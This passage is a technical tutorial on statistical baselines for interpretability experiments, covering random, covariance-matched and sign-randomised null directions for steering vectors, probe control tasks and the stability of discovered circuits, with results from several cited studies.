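Matching the output has drawbacks too. A direction that the model barely responds to may need a very large push, which can move the activation far outside its normal range. The match also holds only for the chosen prompts and the number of tokens measured. Since the approximation fails for larger pushes, Luo and colleagues find each strength by trial on the model and accept it when the divergence over 16 tokens is between 0.09 and 0.11. For a first experiment, equal length is a reasonable choice, as long as the experimenter also reports the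 KL divergence for both kinds of push. If random pushes disturb the model much less, matching the output is the better choice.

In Qwen3-14B, random directions raised the anti-sycophancy score by 1.12 on average when they changed the output as much as the steering vector did. That is 26.5% of the steering vector's 4.23, so about a quarter of the effect occurs with almost any direction that changes the output that much. The rest depends on the direction, and reversing the steering vector lowered the score by 3.90. A p-value alone wouldn't show how much of the effect random directions produce, so the experimenter should also report their average effect.

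### Searching layers and strengths for random directions too

The experimenter in the example chose her layer and strength because they worked well for the steering vector. Random directions tested only at those settings are at a disadvantage, since they might do better at others. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) points out that researchers rarely know the right layer in advance, and that testing a vector at one fixed layer can hide a strong effect, which is also true of random vectors. She should therefore run the whole search on the selection set for each random control, drawing a new direction at every layer, and test only that control's best setting on the confirmation set.

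Suppose the experimenter's search included negative strengths, but she tested the 99 random directions only at the positive strength she had chosen. A random direction that lowers accuracy by 6 points would raise it by about 6 if she reversed it. If random effects are symmetric around zero and she can reliably pick the better sign using the selection set, allowing both signs would roughly double the number that match the steering vector, from 3 to 6, and raise the p-value from 0.04 to 0.07.

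A full search over layers and strengths takes a lot of compute. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, tries every second layer between the 25th and 80th percentiles of depth and, for methods with an adjustable strength, whole numbers from −3 to 3. It usually discards any setting that changes the output on ordinary prompts by a KL divergence of more than 0.1. In a 32-layer model, that makes about 54 settings, excluding strength zero. Repeating the search for 99 random directions would take 5,346 runs through the selection set, or about 1.07 million answers if that set has 200 questions.

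The experimenter can reduce this by choosing settings without looking at behaviour scores. Luo and colleagues set every strength, for real and random vectors alike, from the KL divergence on neutral prompts, so there was no strength search to repeat. She can choose the layer in a similar way. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) measures how well the positive and negative activations from the construction data separate along the steering vector at each layer, which needs no further runs of the model. This keeps her from picking a layer because steering happened to score well there on the selection questions. The layer may still suit the steering vector better than a random direction, so if she has the compute she should also test the random directions at a few other layers.

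### What one random direction can show

Many studies use only one random direction. In their main experiment, Jung and colleagues had OLMo-3.1-32B write 100 stories in each of four conditions: without steering, steered towards events that change the characters' relationships, steered away from them, and steered the same distance in one random direction. They made the random direction perpendicular to the steering vector, which barely changes a random vector in so many dimensions. The table shows the change in these events' average share of a story, in percentage points. The random effects at strengths 4 and 8 are the differences between the other two columns.

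| Strength | Steering towards, compared with no steering | Random direction, compared with no steering | Steering towards, compared with the random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +5.85 (p = 0.055) | −2.75 | +8.60 (p = 0.002) |
| 8 | +3.60 (p = 0.15) | −3.05 | +6.65 (p = 0.006) |
| 16 | +17.13 (p < 0.001) | −6.58 | +23.70 (p < 0.001) |
| 32 | +26.07 (p < 0.001) | −7.81 | +33.88 (p < 0.001) |

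At strength 16, the random direction clearly changed the stories, lowering the events' share by 6.58 points (95% interval for the change: −11.16 to −1.92). Using it as the baseline instead of no steering therefore makes steering towards the events look stronger and steering away from them look weaker. Steering away reduced their share by 24.36 points compared with no steering, but by only 17.78 compared with the random direction.

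At strengths 4 and 8, steering towards the events clearly beats the random direction, but its advantage over no steering isn't significant. A paper that reported only the comparison with the random direction would have claimed an effect at both strengths. Jung and colleagues avoid this by treating the comparison with no steering as the main one. At strengths 16 and 32, steering works in both directions on either comparison.

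They conclude that a single random direction is a limited control for the effect of disturbing the model, and that it doesn't show what arbitrary directions do in general. The interval around −6.58 covers only the variation between stories, and another random direction might have had no effect or raised the share. With one random direction ($B = 1$), the smallest possible p-value is 0.5.

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* uses five random directions of matched length and repeats its main calculation with each. In the original answer format, the steering vector's average advantage over the random direction was 4.94 in standardised units, and it ranged from 4.84 to 5.06 depending on the direction. With reversed answers, the advantage was about zero, ranging from −0.17 to 0.18. The choice of direction made little difference to these averages, but they pool many combinations of model and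 behaviour, and single combinations could vary more. Five directions are too few for a useful p-value, since the smallest possible is 1/6.

### A grid of 48 comparisons

Xun compared steering with random directions in six sizes of Pythia at eight points in training, after replacing the faulty 2.8B checkpoints. The steering vector was the direction that a probe used to read the right answer from the activations. Xun added it with length 1 and compared the effect $e$ on the answer score with the effects of random directions of equal length at the same layer:

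$$z = \frac{e - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the random effects. Unlike the p-value from ranks, $z$ has no fixed limit, but turning it into a probability requires assuming that the random effects follow a normal distribution.

In 43 of the 48 combinations, $z$ was between −2 and 2, although the probes could read the answer almost perfectly throughout. The exceptions were 410M at step 2,000 (−2.65), 2.8B at steps 1,000 and 2,000 (−2.68 and −2.48), and 12B at steps 2,000 and 8,000 (−2.43 and +2.49).

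About 4.6% of the values in a normal distribution fall outside this range, so roughly two of the 48 would do so by chance. If the combinations were independent, five or more would fall outside about 7% of the time. Xun doesn't state how many random directions each combination used, and a small number gives a poor estimate of $\sigma$. With ten directions, about four of the 48 would fall outside the range by chance.

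The single positive result therefore needs no special explanation. Xun treats it cautiously, noting that it had disappeared by step 16,000. The evidence that steering backfires early in training is stronger. All 12 values at steps 1,000 and 2,000 are negative, compared with 15 of the 36 later ones. The 12 aren't fully independent, since they include two checkpoints of each model, but they are unlikely to all be negative by chance.

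Steering may still have an effect in the 43 cases where the result fell inside the range. In the 12B model, a typical random direction changed the score on a single task by 0.033, twice the largest average effect of a probe direction anywhere in the grid, so the test could easily miss a small real effect in that model. A push of length 1 may also be too weak, though Xun reports that stronger pushes had no more effect in these 43 cases.

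### Testing for a direction before steering

Aamir and Bin Adil wanted to know whether their two small models had a direction for giving in to a user who challenges a correct answer. They decided to intervene on a model only if they could first predict from its activations whether it would give in.

They used half of the questions for this test and reserved the rest for the intervention. For each question on which the model sometimes gave in and sometimes held firm, they subtracted the average activation for one outcome from the average for the other. They then averaged these differences over questions to get the candidate direction. Comparing outcomes within a question keeps the topic from influencing the result.

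They then held out each question in turn and scored it with a direction built from the others. To find the score expected from meaningless labels, they shuffled the outcomes within each question 20 times and repeated the procedure. As a positive control, they used the same procedure to find a direction that must exist, the difference between prompts with and without a challenge. They had decided in advance that a passing score must be at least 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing, and must exceed the shuffled average by two standard deviations.

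| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the data used to build the direction | 0.623 | 0.708 |
| Best score on held-out questions | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Shuffled average plus two standard deviations | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| Positive control | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Both models fell short of the 0.70 mark, so Aamir and Bin Adil never tested the direction by intervening. Llama would have passed if they had scored the direction on the same data they used to find it.

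Qwen's score is slightly above the shuffled threshold, but even this small success is doubtful. The score comes from the best of 28 layers, while the shuffled scores average 0.504. If every shuffle had also kept its best layer, that average should have been noticeably above 0.5. The experiment seems to have selected the best layer for the real labels but not for the shuffled ones.

The perfect result on the positive control shows that the procedure can find an easy signal. Prompts with a challenge are longer and formatted differently, so the control doesn't show how well the procedure would find a subtle signal. The negative result also covers only one way of building the direction, at the last token of the prompt, in two models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

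A direction can pass such a test and still fail to steer a model. Xun's probes were almost perfect, yet steering along them did no better than random, and of the four models Jung and colleagues tested, Gemma had the highest probe scores but couldn't be steered as intended. Whether a direction that fails the test could still steer a model is an open question. Aamir and Bin Adil expect that it couldn't, but leave the experiment to future work.

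## Comparison directions built from the same data

The 99 random directions in the invented experiment were a weak comparison because they are almost perpendicular to the steering vector and point mostly where the model's activations hardly vary. A stricter test uses directions built from the model's own activations, or even from the same 400 contrast pairs. Some steering vectors outperform every random direction and still fail this test, and it isn't obvious what such a failure means.

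### Directions the model actually uses

A model's activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much they vary in each. To draw a covariance-matched direction, the experimenter saves many activations, subtracts their average from each, multiplies each result by its own random number from a normal distribution, and adds them up. The sum tends to point in directions where the activations vary most. She then scales it to the right dose, as with any other random direction.

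In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) compared covariance-matched directions with isotropic ones, which are equally likely to point anywhere. They pushed activations in the middle of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, on about 2 million tokens of web text. Covariance-matched pushes changed the model's predictions more than isotropic pushes of the same length. A steering vector can therefore outperform an isotropic direction just because the model barely responds to the isotropic one.

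Lee and Heimersheim also found a flaw in an earlier baseline. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, generated random activations with a realistic mean and covariance, and pushed the original activation $x$ towards one of them, $x'$. That direction, $x' - x$, includes $-x$, so the push gradually erases what the model has computed. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two random activations, which leaves out $x$ and cancels the mean.

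The change undid one of the earlier findings. Pushes towards other real activations had seemed to affect the model more than pushes towards random ones, as one would expect if real activations differ along features the model uses. When $x$ was removed from both kinds of push, their effects were almost the same. Heimersheim and Mendel have since noted in their post that they are less confident in the result.

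### Three stricter families

Principal components are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A principal-component null draws random directions from the space spanned by the first few components.

A sign-randomised null reuses the contrast pairs. The program flips a coin for each pair, swaps the positive and negative members if it comes up tails, and averages the differences as before. If $d_i$ is the activation difference for pair $i$ and $\epsilon_i$ is randomly 1 or −1, the new vector is

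$$v^{*} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\epsilon_i\, d_i$$

| Family | What it preserves | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Only the dose | All structure in the activations |
| Covariance-matched | How much the activations vary in each direction | The contrast pairs and their labels |
| Principal-component | The few directions with the most variation | The labels, and all other directions |
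| Sign-randomised | The pairs, their differences and the averaging | Which member of each pair is the positive one |

The families also differ in how closely they resemble the steering vector. If a family's directions have covariance $M$ before scaling, and $u$ is the steering vector scaled to length 1, the standard deviation of their cosine similarity with $u$ is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{u^\top M u}{\operatorname{tr} M}}$$

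where $\operatorname{tr} M$ is the total variance over all dimensions. For isotropic directions this gives $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$, as before. If 4% of the variance lies along the steering vector, it gives 0.2.

The p-value for the sign-randomised family assumes exchangeability. If the labels made no difference, each $d_i$ would be as likely to be $-d_i$, independently of the other pairs. The real vector would then be one more random draw, and its rank among the others would give a valid p-value. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) relies on the same symmetry for a test that flips the signs of paired differences, and notes that the test is then exact rather than a large-sample approximation.

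The assumption fails if the members of each pair consistently differ in something other than the intended property. In the anti-sycophancy pairs that Luo and colleagues used, the positive answer always begins with "No" and the negative one with "Yes", so a vector that encoded only the opening word could also pass this test.

### How the Qwen3-14B vector did

In their SteerCheck audit, Luo and colleagues compared one anti-sycophancy vector, at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B, with 320 directions from each of three families. They measured each direction's average effect on 128 test items, matching doses by output change. The principal-component family used the first eight components. The isotropic column repeats the earlier result, in which the steering vector raised the score by 4.23 and the corrected p-value had to be below 0.01.

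| | Isotropic | Principal-component | Sign-randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile of effects | 2.35 | 3.84 | 4.12 |
| Directions with an effect of at least 4.23 | 0 of 320 | 0 of 320 | 4 of 320 |
| Corrected p-value | 0.0093 | 0.0093 | 0.0156 |
| Average effect passes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Standard deviation of cosine with the steering vector | 0.014 | 0.338 | 0.577 |
| Directions with cosine of at least 0.5 | 0% | 7.8% | 25.3% |

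The vector narrowly failed the sign-randomised comparison. It would have passed with two matching directions instead of four, or at the usual threshold of 0.05.

The table also shows that the principal-component family is far from neutral. For random directions in an eight-dimensional space, a standard deviation of 0.338 means that about 90% of the steering vector's squared length lies within that space. Even so, a random mixture of the eight components rarely reproduces the vector closely.

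In a later test on 64 facts, the Qwen3-14B vector's p-values rose in the same order, from 0.009 for the isotropic family to 0.050 for the principal-component family and 0.081 for the sign-randomised one.

A second part of the audit tested whether the steering vector avoids lowering the score on individual questions. Luo and colleagues compared the vector with the other directions on the seventh-smallest of the 128 score changes, which is close to the fifth percentile. For the vector, this change was −1.50, so it lowered the score by at least 1.50 on seven questions. The vector failed the test against all three families, with corrected p-values of 0.969, 0.872 and 0.794. The first p-value implies that 310 of the 320 isotropic directions did at least as well as the vector.

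This failure counts less against the vector than it seems to, because the test favors weak directions. A direction that hardly affects sycophancy can't make any question much worse, so a vector has to help on nearly every question to beat it. Luo and colleagues also don't know how often a good vector would pass with 128 items, and they treat the failure as a lack of evidence for the claim. But the audit required a vector to pass both tests against all three families, so the overall result was negative.

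### Why the swapped vectors resemble the original

Randomly swapping hundreds of pairs can still produce a vector close to the original direction or its reverse, even though such vectors average to zero.

Let $p_i = d_i \cdot u$ be the part of pair $i$'s difference that lies along the steering vector. The part of the swapped vector along $u$ is

$$v^{*}\cdot u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\epsilon_i\, p_i$$

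The signs are independent and average to zero, so the variance of this sum is $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum p_i^2$, and its standard deviation is $\operatorname{rms}(p_i)/\sqrt{n}$. (The root mean square, or rms, is the square root of the average squared value.) For the same reason, the products of different pairs cancel on average in the squared length of $v^{*}$, which leaves a typical length of $\operatorname{rms}(\|d_i\|)/\sqrt{n}$. The cosine similarity is the first quantity divided by the second, so $\sqrt{n}$ drops out and the standard deviation of the cosine is about

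$$A = \frac{\operatorname{rms}(p_i)}{\operatorname{rms}(\|d_i\|)}$$

This is the earlier formula for a family's overlap, with $M$ set to the average of $d_i d_i^\top$. For the audited vector, $A$ is 0.606, close to the measured 0.577.

Suppose every difference has length 10 and a component of length 6 along the steering vector, so $A$ is 0.6. Adding more pairs makes the swapped vectors shorter but not less similar to the original.

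| Contrast pairs | Typical part along the steering vector | Typical total length | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.6 |
| 400 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.6 |
| 1,600 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.6 |

Dose matching then scales the short vectors back up to full strength. If all the contrast pairs had exactly the same difference, every swapped vector would be a multiple of the steering vector. After scaling, about half would equal the steering vector and the rest would equal its reverse, so the p-value would be about 0.5 however well the vector steers. A cleaner set of contrast pairs can therefore make this test harder to pass.

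If the original vector is longer than the swapped ones before scaling, that is evidence that the labels matter. With 400 pairs whose differences are identical, it would typically be about 20 times as long as a swapped one. The experimenter can compare these lengths without running the model again, and more pairs do help here. But this test is easy to pass, because any consistent difference between the members of the pairs, such as a fixed opening word, makes the original longer. Passing it also doesn't show that the direction steers the model.

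$A$ can be high either because the pairs agree, with every $p_i$ large and positive, or because they disagree along the same line, with some $p_i$ strongly positive and others strongly negative. The average of $p_i$ equals the length of the unscaled steering vector, so dividing that length by $\operatorname{rms}(p_i)$ distinguishes the two cases. The ratio is close to 1 if the pairs agree and close to 0 if they mostly cancel.

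### The same overlap in 21 other cases

Luo and colleagues calculated $A$ for three sets of contrast pairs at seven layers each, and simulated 4,000 swapped vectors for each of the 21 combinations. In the table, benign compliance means going along with harmless requests.

| Contrast pairs | $A$ | Standard deviation of the cosine | Cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-sycophancy, Qwen3-14B | 0.42–0.98 | 0.44–0.92 | 15–48% |
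| Benign compliance, Qwen3-14B | 0.78–0.97 | 0.64–0.87 | 32–46% |
| Anti-sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.44–0.98 | 0.45–0.92 | 15–47% |

The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.979 with the simulated standard deviations and an average error of 0.075. An earlier measure based on the signal-to-noise ratio had matched the audited vector by coincidence, but its correlation over the 21 combinations was only 0.26, so they dropped it.

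Some layers were much worse than the audited one. At these layers, nearly half of the swapped vectors had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the original, which is close to the maximum share possible for a symmetric family. But all 21 combinations come from two related series of Qwen models, and layers of the same model aren't independent. Contrast pairs for other behaviours or models could overlap much less. The formula is also an approximation, and it becomes less accurate when the pair differences vary a lot in length.

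### How the effect changes with similarity

Because the random seed had been recorded, Luo and colleagues could regenerate the 960 comparison directions exactly and compare each one's effect with its cosine similarity to the steering vector. The bins below cover 846 of the 960 directions.

| Average cosine | Directions | Average effect | Share of the steering vector's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | 31 | −3.40 | −80% |
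| −0.49 | 60 | −0.70 | −17% |
| −0.12 | 102 | 1.09 | 26% |
| 0.00 | 374 | 1.23 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 53 | 2.31 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 82 | 3.07 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 63 | 3.60 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 55 | 3.84 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 26 | 4.13 | 97% |

The isotropic directions alone averaged the 26.5% mentioned earlier, while directions with a cosine of only 0.3 to the steering vector reached 73%. The effect grew slowly at higher cosines, so many directions that are only loosely similar to the steering vector work nearly as well as the vector itself.

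Dose matching may explain some of this. Suppose a direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the steering vector and the rest of it hardly affects the model's output. To reach the required output change, the search has to raise the direction's strength to about 3.3 times that of the steering vector, which makes its component along the steering vector as large as in the original experiment. With vectors of equal length, the effect at a cosine of 0.3 would probably be smaller.

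A separate experiment by Luo and colleagues gave a similar curve. It used vectors whose cosine with the gradient of the behaviour score was known. The gradient is the direction in which a small push raises the score fastest. Raising the cosine tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.20, increased the effect only from 1.70 to 4.27. The steering vector's cosine with the gradient was just 0.15. An artificial vector with the same cosine, made from the gradient and an unrelated direction, raised the score by 3.94, or 93% of the steering vector's effect.

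Luo and colleagues analysed the cosines after seeing the main result, and their analysis covers one behaviour, one layer, one model and one way of building the vector. They didn't assign the cosines experimentally, and the bins mix three families that also differ in other ways. However, the rank correlation between cosine and effect was 0.94 within the sign-randomised family alone, so mixing the families doesn't fully explain the pattern. They say the most important question they leave open is whether the pattern holds elsewhere.

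### What a failed comparison means

The four swapped vectors that matched or beat the steering vector had cosines of 0.93, 0.87, 0.86 and 0.80 with it. About 15 of the 320 swapped vectors had a cosine of at least 0.9. The steering vector therefore had to beat nearly all of its near-copies to pass, and a near-copy can score higher because of a small quirk in the 128 test items. On this reading, the failure shows only that slightly different versions of the vector work about as well, which is not a flaw in the vector.

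The p-value is still valid. If the labels made no difference and exchangeability held, a vector would get a p-value of 0.01 or less at most 1% of the time, however many near-copies the family contained. Luo and colleagues accept this and leave their negative result unchanged.

Both points are correct because they concern different errors. Exchangeability limits how often a useless vector passes, so a pass is strong evidence if that assumption holds. Near-copies make a good vector fail more often, so a failure is weak evidence when $A$ is high. When $A$ is 0.05, a failure is a serious problem, because it means that vectors quite unlike the original steer just as well.

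Removing the near-copies and recalculating the p-value isn't sound, because the ranking argument depends on including all the random assignments. Discarding the strongest competitors will also nearly always make the p-value smaller. An experimenter can still describe the effects of the less similar vectors, as in the table of cosines, without giving a p-value.

Averages can hide the near-copies completely. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) compared steering vectors for seven behaviours in four models, at 109 settings in total, with label-swapped vectors of equal length. The swapped vectors had an average effect close to zero, while the real ones averaged 0.124. Raj concludes from this and two other comparisons that the effects are specific to the learned directions. But a set of swapped vectors made up entirely of copies and reversed copies of the real ones would also average about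 zero.

The upper end of the swapped vectors' effects is more informative. The real vector's effect exceeded their 97.5th percentile at 72.5% of the settings, and exceeded the same percentile for isotropic directions of equal length at 96%. The swapped-vector figure ranged from 53% for Llama 3.1 to 96% for Llama 2. With only 20 swapped vectors per setting, the 97.5th percentile is almost the maximum, so a single near-copy could decide the outcome. Raj treats these percentages as descriptive for the same reason.

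### When two strict nulls disagree

A covariance-matched null and a shuffled-label null test different things, so they can lead to opposite conclusions. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) showed models a multiple-choice question with a note that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option, then asked them to explain that answer. Eftekharizadeh found a direction that encodes which option the note named, erased it from the activations, and measured how much the start of the explanation changed.

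In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing this direction had a clearly larger effect than erasing covariance-matched directions in all three runs, though the effect was tiny, at 0.28% of the effect of changing the expert's choice in the prompt. Erasing directions fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61–76% of the real direction's effect, so most of that effect doesn't depend on having the right labels. The scrambled directions come from the same activation differences as the real one and may overlap with it. Their cosine similarities to the real direction would help explain the 61–76%.

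Eftekharizadeh also measured how much each erasure removed, because vectors of equal length can remove different amounts. The scrambled directions removed 0.83 to 1.04 times as much as the real one, so that comparison was fair. In a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, a different intervention passed against both nulls, but it changed the activations about 3 times as much as the scrambled directions did and about 12 times as much as the covariance-matched ones. It could have passed simply because it changed the activations more.

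If an effect is large enough, the choice of null may not matter. In one test from *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026), 95% of the results with random directions fell between −0.075 and 0.065. Shuffled labels gave a range about twice as wide, from −0.147 to 0.141. The real result was 0.761, far outside both ranges.

### Vectors that passed the full audit

After the anti-sycophancy audit, Luo and colleagues tried two other kinds of vector in two models to check whether any vector could pass the test. One makes the model continue English text in French, and the other makes its output less toxic. They used 512 test items and 999 directions per family, and again required a pass on both the average and the worst cases.

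| Model | Vector | Average effect | Effect near the fifth percentile | Full audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | French | 12.5 | 7.17 | Pass |
| Qwen3-14B | Less toxic | 1.12 | −0.29 | Fail |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | French | 1.23 | 0.53 | Pass |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Less toxic | 2.65 | 0.61 | Pass |

Even the worst cases can therefore pass the audit. But this time the program built the sign-randomised family by swapping exactly eight pairs in every block of 16, so whatever all the pairs have in common cancels completely. A vector built this way can resemble the original only through differences between pairs, which should make near-copies rarer. The anti-sycophancy vector might have done better under the same rule.

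Balanced swaps may make the p-values somewhat too small. The exact ranking argument requires the true labelling to be one of the assignments that the program could have drawn. The true labelling swaps no pairs, so a program that always swaps half of them can never produce it.

The three passes are also sensitive to small departures from exchangeability. Luo and colleagues tested this with a parameter $\Gamma$, which is 1 when exchangeability holds exactly. None of the three still passed in a conservative calculation with $\Gamma = 1.10$. In the usual definition, $\Gamma$ limits the odds of one orientation of a pair over the other, so 1.10 allows a probability of up to 52.4% instead of 50%. Over 400 pairs with independent orientations, a probability of 52.4% would raise the expected number in one orientation from 200 to about 210, or by one standard deviation.

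A violation of that size is quite possible. In a later set of questions, the activation differences varied with the truth label or the prompt template in 19 of 30 planned tests. When Luo and colleagues kept only the random assignments that were reasonably balanced over these groups, none of their four conclusions changed, but they note that this doesn't establish exchangeability. The three passes are best read as evidence that the audit can detect strong vectors, but their p-values shouldn't be taken literally.

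### Choosing a null for each claim

The right comparison depends on what the experimenter wants to say about her vector.

| Claim | What to compare it with | How to read a failure |
|---|---|---|
| "Steering changes behaviour" | The same questions without steering, with an interval from resampling templates | The test shows no clear effect; more templates may help |
| "This direction beats arbitrary ones" | Isotropic and covariance-matched directions at the same dose | Many unrelated pushes work as well |
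| "The labels matter" | Sign-randomised vectors at the same dose, reported with $A$ and their cosines | Serious if $A$ is low, inconclusive if it is high |

Testing the first claim requires a measure of the behaviour itself, but no random directions. Luo and colleagues had three people rate free-text answers about 64 facts. When the user was wrong, steering raised the number of correct answers by 1 in Qwen3-14B and by 11 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The margin between two answer scores can therefore rise a lot with very little change in what the model writes.

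For the second claim, the covariance-matched family is usually the better comparison, because it rules out the possibility that the steering vector outperforms random directions only by pointing where activations vary. Principal-component directions are a reasonable alternative, but the result depends on the number of components. With too few, the family may consist largely of directions that make up the steering vector itself.

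The third claim requires a control that keeps the data and breaks only their link to the labels. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) similarly chooses a control for each of its measures. It shuffles labels when testing whether a classifier can predict a category from the activations, and scrambles the activations' dimensions when testing measures of their geometry.

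In the invented experiment, 3 of 99 isotropic directions matched the 6-point gain, so the second claim has some support and the third is untested. Testing 99 covariance-matched directions would take as many answers as the first test. Before she tests sign-randomised vectors, which would take as many again, she should compute $A$ from the 400 saved differences, which takes seconds. If $A$ is 0.9, a large share of the sign-randomised vectors will be near-copies of her own, and she can expect the test to fail even if the labels matter a lot.

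## The same checks for probes, circuits and sparse autoencoders

Much interpretability research uses probes, circuits or sparse autoencoders instead of steering vectors. A circuit is a small set of model components and the connections between them that researchers believe carries out one task. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each activation as the sum of a few directions from a long list, in the hope that each direction stands for one recognisable concept. The checks on weights, arithmetic and data splits apply to all three unchanged, but the experimenter has to work out for each one what to resample and what counts as a random result.

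### Random labels for probes

In the invented experiment, the 400 contrast pairs produce 800 activations of 4,096 numbers each. A linear probe has enough weights that it could almost certainly separate all 800 perfectly under any labelling, even a random one, so its accuracy on the training data is uninformative. A flexible probe can also do well on held-out data simply because the test items contain something it has memorised.

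Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 part-of-speech labels and used that label wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. ELMo can't have learned these arbitrary labels, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

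| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer adds 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control. Such a probe could get most of its accuracy by recognising words and memorising their usual part of speech. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowers accuracy and more than triples selectivity. Dropout, then the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity, didn't reliably increase selectivity.

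Later work questioned what the control measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, whereas the control gives it one label, so the best model for a control task simply memorises each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes read a randomly initialised model. Control accuracy therefore also depends on how easily a probe can identify words from the activations. Selectivity is useful for comparing probes on the same activations, but differences in selectivity between layers or models are harder to interpret.

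To test how much a probe can memorize, a control task has to assign random labels to something that recurs between training and test inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a control task only as one that assigns random labels to inputs. But if every input gets its own random label, nothing learned in training helps with a new input, and the control probe scores at chance however flexible it is. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels between whole sequences. On one task, its control probes averaged between 0.498 and 0.502, against a baseline of 0.5, while the real probes scored at least 0.9997. This kind of control can reveal a leak or a skewed baseline, but it doesn't measure the probe's capacity.

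*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to probes that separate successful from failed activations at different positions in a model's reasoning. Success rates differ between positions, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, which measures how well a probe can score from position alone. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, which preserves the success rates but breaks the link between labels and individual questions. At the layers used in the main text, all 50 probes trained on real labels beat those trained on shuffled labels, with an average advantage in AUC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

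An experimenter whose questions come from templates can give each template a random label and train a control probe on those labels. If she splits the data by question, the control score measures how much a probe gains from recognising templates. If she keeps all of a template's questions in the same split, the control score should fall to chance, and a higher score suggests a leak, such as the identical activations that Zolfaghari found. To get a p-value, she can shuffle the real labels within templates many times, repeat the layer search for each shuffle, and use the ranking formula for random directions.

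To put a bootstrap interval on a probe's score, a researcher should resample whole templates in the test data. If she also wants to use the probe's direction, for steering for example, she should refit the probe on resampled training templates and compare the directions. When there are more dimensions than training examples, very different directions can separate the classes equally well, so the direction may vary even if the score is stable.

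### How researchers find and test a circuit

Researchers represent a language model as a graph. The nodes are its attention heads (parts of a layer that copy information between tokens) and its other sublayers, called MLPs. An edge connects two nodes if one uses the other's output. A circuit is a subset of the model's edges. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges in total.

A model given the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" should continue with a number above 73. To test a circuit, the experimenter runs the model on this prompt but replaces the activations passing along edges outside the circuit with those from a corrupted prompt, such as one in which the war began in 1901. If the answers match the full model's, the circuit is faithful.

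To find a circuit, a researcher can corrupt one edge at a time, measure how much the output changes, average that change over many prompts and keep the edges with the largest average effect. Doing this exactly for every edge takes a lot of compute, so most researchers estimate the effects from gradients. The best-known method is edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP-IG refines it by averaging gradients over several steps between the clean and the corrupted prompt.

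### How much circuits change when the data change

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested how stable the resulting circuits are in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They used three standard tasks: the greater-than task above, indirect object identification (working out who receives something in a sentence) and subject–verb agreement.

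The instability begins with the scores of single edges. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was about half the mean. For EAP's estimates, it often exceeded the mean. Some of the variation is therefore real, because an edge can matter more on one prompt than on another, and EAP's approximation adds to it.

They then resampled the prompts with replacement 100 times and repeated the whole search each time. They compared every pair of circuits with the Jaccard index, which for edge sets $E_1$ and $E_2$ is

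$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

Two circuits of 20 edges that share 18 have an index of 0.82, and two that share 14 have an index of 0.54. Two random sets of 20 edges from GPT-2 small would almost never share any. The researchers also measured the circuit error, the proportion of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. In the table, "new data" means freshly generated data sets for the same task.

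| Task and model | Jaccard, resampled | Error, resampled | Jaccard, new data | Error, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
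| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
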